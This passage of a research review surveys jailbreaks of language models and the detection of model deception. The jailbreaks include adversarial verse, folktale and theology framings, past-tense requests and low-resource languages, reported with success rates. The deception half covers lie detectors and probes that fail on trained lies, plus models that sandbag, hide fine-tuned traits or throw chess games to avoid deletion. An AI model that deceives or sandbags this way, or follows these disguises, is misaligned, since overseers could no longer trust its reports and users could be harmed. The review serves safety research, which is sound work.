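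Sorokoletova and colleagues, from the same research group, later ran the AILuminate prompts and a set of poetic versions on Qwen3-14B. The rates were 10.44% for prose and 46.92% for verse, close to the earlier averages. No single poetic device, such as rhyme, was responsible for the effect.

### Folktales, theology and bureaucratic jargon

Fiction can also get past refusal training. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the group hid harmful requests in 40 short science-fiction stories and asked models to analyse them as a folklorist would. They tested the same 25 models plus Gemini 3 Pro. On average, 71.3% of the answers were unsafe, though one table's caption suggests this figure may cover only the ten most effective stories. Anthropic's models averaged 47.5%, compared with 30% on the hand-written poems.

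The increase may be due as much to competing objectives as to style, because the analysis task gives the model something else to do. It doesn't necessarily mean that stories are less familiar to models than poems are. The paper also doesn't report a rate for the same requests in plain prose.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models, many of them released in 2026, on plain AILuminate prompts and on versions rewritten in five styles. Models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the plain prompts and about 55% of the rewritten ones. The rate ranged from 36.83% for a stream-of-consciousness memoir to 64.68% for a pastiche of medieval theology. The other styles included folktales and bureaucratic jargon.

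All five styles came with an analysis task, so this study can't separate the two weaknesses either. The researchers also told the AI judges to label an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain. That rule makes little difference for plain requests, which mostly get a flat refusal, but it could add many unsafe labels for rambling literary analysis. The true gap is probably smaller than 51 points, though judging alone is unlikely to account for most of it.

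### Has the gap shrunk in newer models?

No published study appears to have repeated the verse test on models released in 2026. Comparing the 2025 verse rates with the rates for the five styles would be misleading, because the later test is much harder. Five models took part in both:

| Model | Automatic verse | Five other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.9% | 55.6% |
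| gpt-oss-20b | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6% | 61.5% |

The models that resisted verse best had the largest increases. Either their resistance did not carry over to other styles, or the analysis tasks and strict judging explain this pattern.

Comparing older and newer models within the later study is a fairer test of progress, and the trend there depends on the developer. The rate fell from 63.8% for Qwen 3 Max Thinking to 41.1% for the newer Qwen 3.6 Plus, but at xAI it rose from 54.2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 77.2% for Grok 4.20. DeepSeek's two models were about level, at 72.6% and 74.5%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, 81.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 73.2%. GPT-5.4 was at 30.2%.

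Anthropic's newer models had the lowest overall rates of unsafe answers, at 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither gave any unsafe answers about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in any of the five styles, while Gemini 3 Flash gave unsafe answers on this subject 88.9% of the time. Refusal can therefore carry over to unusual styles, at least on a subject that a developer takes especially seriously. But both Claude models are also larger than Claude Haiku 4.5, so their lower overall rates may be due to size rather than age.

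The strongest evidence that unusual forms can fail to bypass refusals comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). Franco tested fixed disguises, such as encodings, ciphers, role-play and encyclopedia-style framing, on a taxonomy of 7,826 harmful requests. Of 46,956 attempts against each model, 80 (0.17%) succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) against Claude Fable 5. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges called the answer harmful, a much stricter rule than Galisai and colleagues used.

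This doesn't prove that the models recognise harm in any form. Jailbreakers have used these disguises for years, so developers have probably added them to their training data, and an encoded request is no longer atypical. The disguises also didn't include verse or anything like medieval theology. Fable 5 has separate safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, so its rate doesn't measure refusal training alone.

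Franco also tried rephrasing each request once with a persuasive argument. This worked on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.42% to Fable 5 and 7.63% to the newer Fable 5.1. The comparison is imperfect because a different and probably stronger model wrote the arguments for Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports that Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

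Developers' models also differ in how they respond to undisguised requests. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for things like radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardly ever complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Plain requests now reveal little about the safer models' weaknesses. Anthropic introduced harder safety tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 because the older ones were nearing saturation.

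The gap has nearly closed for well-known disguises on Anthropic's recent models, but it was still large for unfamiliar literary styles with an added task in most models tested in spring 2026. The evidence on style alone is a year old.

### Requests in the past tense

Changing the tense of a request alters it less than turning it into a poem. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found that leading language models often comply with harmful requests phrased in the past tense. *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) applied the idea to three image generators: Google's Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and the open model Stable Diffusion XL. Besides changing the tense, its method, PAST2HARM, uses a program that tries again with a stronger historical setting if the generator refuses, and pushes for a more harmful picture if it complies.

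The paper's abstract gives success rates of 83% for Nano Banana Pro, 67% for GPT-Image-2 and 100% for Stable Diffusion XL. A table in the same paper gives lower averages of 33.8% for a single past-tense request and 62.3% with the follow-ups. Different limits on the number of attempts might explain the mismatch. In the table, nearly half of the final rate came from the follow-ups, so the change of tense can't explain all of it.

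Even the 33.8% is difficult to interpret. Stable Diffusion XL has comparatively weak safeguards, yet its rate for a single request was 37.5%, only about three points above Nano Banana Pro's 34.2%. Something other than refusal must therefore be limiting Stable Diffusion XL's rate, such as its ability to draw what the prompt describes.

Mukhopadhyay's possible explanation for the effect of tense is that refusal datasets consist overwhelmingly of present-tense instructions, so models may learn to associate harm with the present tense and to treat the past tense as harmless history or education. Someone could check the claim about the datasets by counting tenses in them, and the claim about what models learn by retraining a model on past-tense refusals.

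One of Mukhopadhyay's own results counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that past-tense requests bypass refusal training only because they are unfamiliar. Future-tense requests worked less well, though they should be unfamiliar too if refusal data are nearly all in the present tense. The historical framing probably matters as well. Asking how people once did something is partly a different request, and models have good reasons to answer questions about history.

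### Less widely used languages

To see how well refusal holds up outside English, Krasnodębska and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60% | 3.29% |
| French | 1.55% | 0.93% |
| Polish | 2.25% | 3.29% |
| Czech | 12.95% | 2.79% |
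| Slovenian | 33.65% | 7.43% |
| Latvian | 34.55% | 5.64% |
| Average of six high-resource languages | 2.02% | 1.61% |
| Average of six low-resource languages | 18.49% | 4.42% |

A *low-resource* language is one with little text and few tools for training models. The smaller Llama was about nine times as likely to give an unsafe answer in these languages as in high-resource ones, while the larger one was less than three times as likely. The study classes Polish as low-resource, but both models handled it about as well as the high-resource languages. The researchers generated the requests separately in each language instead of translating one set, so some of the differences may come from the requests.

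They also tested directly whether refusals learned in English carry over to other languages. They took versions of Llama from which other developers had removed the refusal direction and trained them on pairs of answers to prefer the refusal over the unsafe reply. Training on English pairs alone cut the average attack success rate across all 12 languages from 59.38% to 2.52% in the smaller model and from 67.93% to 5.12% in the larger one, so the refusals largely carried over. However, Llama had already had safety training before its refusal direction was removed, and the English examples may have revived old behaviour more than they taught anything new.

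The paper concludes that English examples are not enough. That is a fair reading for the larger model, whose rate in Slovenian was 19.80% after English-only training and 1.47% after training in all 12 languages. But in the same table, the smaller model's average rate was worse after training in all 12 languages (3.52%) than after training in English alone, even though the 12-language training used 12 times as many examples.

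Newer models seem to do well in major languages. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. All seven have very large numbers of speakers, so this result doesn't show how the model performs in Latvian or in languages with even less text.

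Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, examined three languages that are much less common in training data: Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia with about a million native speakers. She translated an existing set of harmful and harmless prompts, checked the translations by hand and tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English. She then added the English refusal vector, a difference in means, to the model's activations. The last column measures how clearly the model's activations separate harmful from harmless prompts, on a scale where 1 means tight, distinct clusters and 0 means overlapping ones:

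| Language | Compliance | With English refusal vector | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.065 |

In English, the separation was 0.356. The vector almost eliminated compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, but the model still complied with more than 40% of them in Bashkir and Tajik. Applying the vector more strongly might have worked in Bashkir, but it would probably also have made the model refuse more harmless requests, as in Joad and colleagues' experiments.

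The model can comply with a harmful request without giving useful help. In Belarusian, it complied with 24% of harmful requests, but the attack success rate was only 16%. The difference may be larger in Bashkir and Tajik if the model understands them poorly, because a confused answer that isn't a refusal can count as compliance. Some of the 88% compliance in Bashkir may therefore come from the model not understanding the request, rather than from mismatched generalisation.

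Ivanova also fitted a refusal vector to each of the other languages and removed it from the model's activations. If a vector controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply more. Removing the Belarusian vector raised compliance in English from about 5% to 93%. Removing the Bashkir vector left English compliance at 6% and didn't increase compliance in Bashkir either. This is probably because the model barely distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in Bashkir, so the difference between its average activations on the two is mostly noise. The result comes from a single 2024 model, but it suggests that adding examples in a missing language may not be enough to produce a useful steering vector for that language.

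## Does the model fail to recognise the unusual case, or recognise it and answer anyway?

The Bashkir results suggest that a model may answer a harmful request because it barely recognises the harm. "Recognise" here means only that the model's activations contain information that distinguishes the request from a harmless one. A model could also recognise the harm and answer anyway. The two failures call for different remedies, but they can't be told apart from the answer alone.

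Suppose a model answers a poem that asks how to build a bomb. If it doesn't recognise the harm, its activations should resemble those for a harmless poem, and a monitor that reads them will miss the request. Developers would have to teach the model that such poems can be harmful. If it recognises the harm but this doesn't trigger a refusal, a probe should still be able to tell the poem from a harmless one, and strengthening the harm signal inside the model should make it refuse. A monitor or a small repair might then be enough.

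A probe that finds a harm signal is better evidence than one that doesn't, because a low score may only mean that the probe measured the wrong direction, as in the two-cluster example. But the model may not use every signal that researchers can read, so the better studies also change the signal and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, challenged the common assumption that the refusal direction also represents harm. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes fixed text that chat software adds after the request. Without that fixed text, models refused much less often, which suggested that the refusal forms at those added tokens.

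Zhao and colleagues then looked at plain harmful requests that the models had wrongly answered. At the end of the request, the activations resembled those for harmful requests that the models had refused, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless requests that the models had answered. The models apparently detected the harm but failed at a later step. Some jailbreak prompts also produced a strong harm signal but a weak refusal signal.

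To test whether the harm direction affects a model's judgment, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harm direction affects judgment. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not, because adding that direction may simply make the word "No" more likely. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding it also produced "No" for a question about making a bomb.

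Zhao and colleagues also report that harm directions can vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A harm direction fitted to requests about weapons might therefore miss blackmail.

### Translated requests

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. The researchers fitted a harm direction to the high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. They measured its *AUROC*, the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages and high in several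 cases where the model rarely refused.

However, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores. As an example with invented numbers, suppose harmless requests score about 0 in every language, harmful ones score about 10 in English and 5 in Khmer, and the model refuses anything above 7. The model would answer the Khmer requests, although a monitor with a threshold of 3 would catch most of them. This combines the two explanations, because the model recognises the harm but too weakly to refuse.

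Adding the harm direction to the activations restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed more of it. A more selective method used a classifier to decide whether to add or remove the direction for each request. After calibration with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

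The remaining failures were of both kinds. On Qwen, 67.8% were requests that the classifier flagged but the model answered even with the direction added. On Gemma, 93.7% were requests that the classifier missed. It is also uncertain what the direction represents. Aziz and colleagues read the activations at the final token and chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most. Other researchers find refusal directions in a similar way, so the scores may partly measure a weak tendency to refuse.

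Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, separated harm from refusal more carefully. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, using malicious prompts that each had a harmless counterpart. In the middle layers, the English harm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the harm directions for five Indian languages. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the English harm direction.

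Adding the harm direction at every step of the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless prompts. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests. This is the clearest case so far of a model that recognises harm and answers anyway. Still, the harm signal was at least 1.5 times as strong in English as in the Indian languages, so weak recognition may have contributed to the harmful answers. The model reasons mostly in English script when it answers in an Indian language, which may help it recognise translated requests.

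These results leave open whether the model in Ivanova's study failed to recognise harm in Bashkir. A vector fitted to Bashkir didn't control refusal. But Aziz and colleagues found that a direction from high-resource languages usually worked better than one fitted to a few examples in the target language, so the model may have a usable signal in Bashkir that the Bashkir vector didn't capture.

### Personas, rewording and code

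Different disguises seem to cause different failures, even in the same model. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak, before the model began its answer:

| Disguise | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| A persona for the model to play | Strong | Weak |
| Rewording of the request | Weak | Strong |
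| Request hidden in computer code | Weak | Weak |

The persona prompts fit the explanation that the model recognises the harm and answers anyway. With rewording and code, it seems more likely that the model fails to recognise the harm. Of the three, rewording is closest to the atypical wordings in earlier sections.

The strong refusal signal for reworded requests is puzzling, since the model answered them. It also conflicts with the paper's claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Perhaps one direction doesn't capture the whole decision. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered the other 29. A probe that used the whole activation distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.85, 0.12 higher than the best single direction.

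The weak harm signals may be misleading too. Chua and colleagues fitted the harm direction to 300 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, so it may miss harm that the model represents differently. The choice of layer also matters. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) report in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* that a harmful prompt's harm signal grows from layer to layer, and that information about the user's intent consolidates later than information about surface form.

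Once Llama began to answer, the harm signal returned. It was about as strong for persona and reworded prompts as for plain harmful requests, and weaker for code. A monitor could catch some cases from the answer that it would miss from the prompt. But by then the answer is harmful text, so the signal doesn't show that the model had recognised the harm in the request.

### What the study of verse found

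Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to explain why Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers much more often to harmful requests in verse than in prose. They took 30 pairs in which the poem had produced an unsafe answer and its prose version a safe one, then removed one poetic device at a time from the poems or added it to the prose. The devices included alliteration, archaic words, inverted syntax, rhyme, metre and metaphor. On average, a change reversed the safety label in about 16% of cases, and no single device was decisive. Removing rhyme from the poems turned 5 of 30 unsafe answers into refusals, and adding it to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers.

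In those seven cases, the researchers had replaced explicit hazardous words to make the lines rhyme, and rhyme itself was not the cause. The model's behaviour changed consistently when they put the explicit words from the prose into the poems and removed them from the prose, but not when they substituted fairly neutral words. The paper concludes that verse works through accumulated stylistic irregularities together with the loss of explicit vocabulary. The evidence for vocabulary seems stronger, though the paper gives no counts for the word swaps.

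If the model recognises harm mainly by explicit words, replacing those words should prevent recognition, and the model would answer. But it would also answer if it recognised the harm either way and only its refusal depended on those words. The ablation measures only the model's answers, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers also looked inside the model, at its attention. As a language model writes each token, it assigns weights to earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded the weights on the prompt during the first 50 tokens of every answer. They condensed them into 72 numbers, which give the average weight on six kinds of token in four groups of layers and three stages of the answer. The kinds of token included figurative language, the harmful instruction and punctuation. Simple probes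 trained on these numbers had the following results:

| Task | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tell verse from prose | 98.5% | 0.997 |
| Predict a safe or unsafe answer to prose | 67.3% | 0.709 |
| Predict a safe or unsafe answer to verse | 65.8% | 0.722 |

Always guessing the more common label would score 50% on the balanced prose set and 53% on verse, so the safety probes detected only a weak signal. More flexible classifiers did about as well.

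The paper concludes that verse changes how the model processes a prompt in ways largely independent of detecting harm. The model does process verse differently, as expected given that the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose and line breaks counted as punctuation. But the study can't show that this difference is independent of detecting harm, because all its prompts were harmful, so no probe could learn to distinguish harmful poems from harmless ones. The safety probes predicted how the model would answer, not whether it had detected harm.

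The safety probes' task should also have been fairly easy, because the weights came from when the model was already writing its answer, and a reader can usually spot a refusal within 50 tokens. The probes still did badly, so the 72 averages have probably lost information that the model has.

Attention patterns show which parts of a prompt a model draws on, but not what information it takes from them or how it uses that information later. Researchers dispute how much attention weights explain a model's output. Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the later processing, and they tested only one model, with its reasoning mode off. Their results are compatible with both explanations.

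### Why smaller models sometimes refuse more

In some families, such as GPT-5, smaller models resisted verse better than larger ones. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have failed to understand the metaphors, or may refuse when an input is ambiguous or unusual. They did not test either explanation.

Bisconti and colleagues tested models on harmful requests hidden in stories and found no substantial effect of model size. Models that resisted usually declined in general terms to analyse the story or gave a minimal answer, and they rarely identified the harmful content. This looks more like caution than recognition, although a model can recognise harm without mentioning it.

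Testing a model on harmless poems would help show whether its safe answers to harmful ones come from caution or from failing to understand them. A cautious model should refuse many of the harmless poems too. A model that doesn't understand verse should be unable to restate a poem's request in plain words, and its "safe" answers should often be replies that miss the point rather than refusals.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, sorted safe answers in this way when they tested the effect of language. They gave models harmful requests along with web pages that would help fulfil them, and required answers in Chinese or Hindi. They then audited non-harmful answers from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while another 51.5% cited language difficulties or were unusable.

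After opening the page, these small models gave harmful answers less often when the requests were in low-resource languages (52.7%) than in English (64.3%), mainly because they failed to understand some of the requests. For four commercial models, the rate was higher in low-resource languages (60.7%) than in English (46.5%).

### Measuring understanding and refusal together

Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured both for the same requests. They paired short first-person videos with 2,902 harmful spoken requests, as if the user were wearing smart glasses. Besides checking whether each model refused, they asked it what the user wanted to do and whether this could cause harm, and if so, to whom and how. An AI judge compared the replies with reference answers. These are the results for six of the nine models, as shares of all requests:

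| Model | Understood and refused | Refused without understanding | Understood but answered | Neither understood nor refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1% | 7.2% | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0% | 15.6% | 17.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 7.2% | 6.2% | 24.0% | 62.6% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 64.5% |

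Both failures are common. Gemini 3 Flash understood most of the requests it answered unsafely, while the four open models at the bottom of the table mostly did not. Across all nine models, the models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest. The smaller Qwen model understood fewer requests than the larger one and also refused fewer, so poor understanding doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

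Asking a model whether a request could cause harm may lead it to recognise harm that it would otherwise have missed. Han and colleagues' figures may therefore overstate how often the models recognised harm while answering. Reading the activations while a model processes the original request would avoid this problem.

Nobody appears to have combined these measurements for verse. The experiment would need harmful and harmless poems, and prose versions of both. Researchers would record whether the model refuses each text, whether it can restate the request plainly, and how strong the harm signal is before it answers. For the harmful poems the model answered, they would then raise the signal to its level in harmful prose. If this restored refusals without changing responses to harmless poems, the model probably recognised the harm too weakly to act on it.

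The experiment should also compare a probe fitted to prose with one fitted to poems. If neither can distinguish new harmful poems from harmless ones, the model probably doesn't recognise the harm. If only the probe fitted to poems can, the model's activations contain the information, but a monitor calibrated on typical requests would miss it.

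## Do detectors trained on typical cases catch the unusual ones?

Several groups have tested whether detectors trained on some kinds of deception also catch others. A model can deceive by saying something false, pretending that it can't do a task, agreeing with a user's mistake to please them, or making a true but misleading statement. Developers who collect examples will probably start with false statements, because these are the easiest to check.

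### Training on half the kinds of lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight families of open models. Earlier detectors had often learned from lies that the model under test had not produced itself, which might explain why they worked badly on new kinds. The researchers therefore got each model to lie in its own words, in 12 settings:

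1. They asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief.
2. They asked again under pressure, for example by threatening the model with deletion or making it speak for a company.
3. If the new answer contradicted the belief, they counted it as a candidate lie.
4. GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with all the background information and removed unclear cases.

In one setting, a model that faces shutdown if its chess rating passes 1200 picks a poor move and then stands by it. In another, a star marks the correct answer in a few worked examples. The model then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies it with arguments about the subject, without mentioning the star.

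In one study, Gemma 3 models were fine-tuned on half the kinds of lie to answer a question such as "Did you lie?" about a transcript, then tested on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, even with longer training. Training on more kinds of lie didn't improve detection of new kinds either.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that on new kinds of lie, the detectors barely beat asking an untrained model. The size of the gain from 0.60 to 0.70 is uncertain, because the untrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored anywhere from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the prompt and the kind of lie. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 on its own lies with simple prompts and no extra training. Some of the lies were easy to spot, though, because the full transcripts in the debate setting included the instruction to lie.

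Whether a detector worked in a new setting depended mostly on how similar that setting looked to the one it was trained on. A detector trained on models that denied an ability involving ASCII text also caught models that played chess badly on purpose. Detectors trained on false statements did not work on role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lies were almost useless for catching models that pretended to lack an ability.

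### Are the unusual lies really lies?

Hopkins and colleagues give three possible explanations for these failures:

- A model may not know why it gave an answer. If the star decided the choice and the model then made up a reason, it is hiding nothing, and no amount of training will teach it to report a cause it can't access.
- Some of the lies may be reflexes. A model that is unsure may switch to the user's opinion because of how the question was framed, without any aim to mislead.
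- A role may change what the model believes. A model playing a press officer may hold different beliefs about a product recall for as long as it plays the part.

In each case, a detector could score well on familiar settings by learning what those settings look like. The study also found that models judged transcripts better when asked whether another AI had lied, which fits the first explanation. But that wording also lets a model answer without breaking character, so the result doesn't settle which explanation is correct. If the reflex or role explanation is right, some of the supposed lies are borderline cases rather than atypical lies. They don't count as lies, so a detector should ignore them.

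Disagreement over the labels shows how hard this is to judge. When GPT-5 reviewed the original labels, it changed about 25% of them, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models favour text presented as their own. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60 to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of lie, in samples of ten or fewer.

But random label errors can't explain much of the gap. If a share *e* of the labels in a balanced test is wrong at random, even a perfect detector will score only 1 − *e* on average. The detectors scored 0.95 on familiar kinds, so no more than about 5% of those labels can be wrong at random. Errors that follow a pattern are more worrying, because a detector can learn the pattern and score well without recognising lies.

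Google DeepMind's interpretability team has argued that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they need to evaluate deception detectors. Even when the labels are correct, a detector can score well by picking up on something other than deception. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes on text embeddings to detect feigned inability. The probes had learned to tell which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

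### True statements that mislead

In the American perjury case *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months, in Zurich. This was true, but he had also had personal accounts in Switzerland, and his answer implied that he had not.

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested whether probes for false statements also catch answers that are true but misleading. Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading truth is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. When he told models to deceive without lying and showed them two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading truth for 74 of the 97 questions and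 Llama 3.1 8B chose it for 67. Mistral 7B did no better than chance.

He then fitted probes to about 6,200 true and false statements. One version used the bare statements, and the other placed each statement in a short dialogue as the answer to a question. The table gives the share of each kind of answer that the probes flagged as deceptive:

| Model and format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
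|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama, dialogue | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma, bare statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral, bare statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

With bare statements, all three probes caught lies much more often than misleading truths. With dialogue, the gap shrank on Llama and Gemma and reversed on Mistral, and false alarms also fell. This is encouraging because the dialogue probes were still trained only on true and false answers.

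Berger attributes the improvement to training on dialogue, but he changed the test at the same time. The probes trained on bare statements were also tested only on bare statements, and a remark about African predators is misleading only if someone has asked about hippopotamuses. Those probes therefore had no way to recognise the deception, yet oddly they still flagged about half of the misleading truths. The dialogue probes may have detected something simpler than deception, such as an answer that doesn't fit the question. Running them on evasive but honest answers would test this. The models were also only reading prepared answers, not trying to deceive anyone, so a real attempt might look different inside the model.

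### Lies that a model has learned to tell

In most of these experiments, a prompt pushes the model to lie. Developers worry more about a model that has picked up an aim in training and conceals it. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, includes both prompted lies and lies that come from training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that two common types of detector performed close to chance in many of the Liars' Bench settings.

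Cooney and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, wanted models that were trained to lie and whose beliefs they could check. They fine-tuned two Qwen models into 13 versions, each with a hidden trait that it denied when asked. One version assumed the user was a woman, and another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. The models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

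They tested three detectors that don't read this reasoning. Apollo is a probe that reads activations during the answer. Did-You-Lie reads them while the model replies to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The researchers set every threshold so that a detector would flag 1% of ordinary harmless answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the medians:

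| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies means that it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.52, which is what a detector would get by catching 4% of lies with no false alarms. The probe's scores still contained useful information, but applying a threshold set on ordinary text lost most of it.

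A language model that read the written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

Training was not the only cause of the failures. When the researchers put the secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead of training it in, Apollo and the unrelated questions still scored near chance, so they were poor at detecting this kind of lie either way. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its weaker results on the trained one.

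### Probes that rank lies backwards

A detector can also do worse than guessing. The research group EleutherAI entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026 and afterwards ran five of its linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but significantly worse than chance on at least one, where it gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

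The choice of calibration set can cause a detector to miss unusual cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes for truth had an AUROC near zero at a model's final layer when they were fitted only to contexts where the model complied. Probes fitted to a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000 at the same layer. An AUROC near zero means that the information is present but the probe's scores are reversed. A likely reason is that the true answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same when it answers honestly but differ when it lies, so a probe fitted only to honest cases can learn either one.

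*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on flattery. It also did poorly when a prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, which made true statements the unexpected ones.

One response is to fit a separate probe to each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examined about 2,000 probes and 16 kinds of deception, and found that a well-matched probe raised the score on one dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. That score is still weak, and choosing the right probe requires knowing which kind of deception to expect.

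EleutherAI had more success with detectors that only read the conversation. The contest's own baseline, a small language model acting as judge, averaged 0.961 on one set of lies but was close to chance on the other. EleutherAI's best version averaged 0.926 across both. It had the judge answer the question itself, then compared that answer with the one in the conversation, which amounts to fact-checking.

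A judge can sometimes detect a lie even when the suspect model's reply contains no clues. In one experiment, Gemma 3 answered 120 trivia questions with the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," though it had consistently known the answers to half of them. Three judges told the two halves apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by considering whether they knew the answer themselves. They did no better than chance when a denial concerned the model itself and no outside fact could settle it. A judge of this type would therefore be least useful for secrets that only the suspect model knows. EleutherAI adds that current benchmarks mostly don't cover omission and slanted reporting, which may contain no false claims.

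### Broader training data

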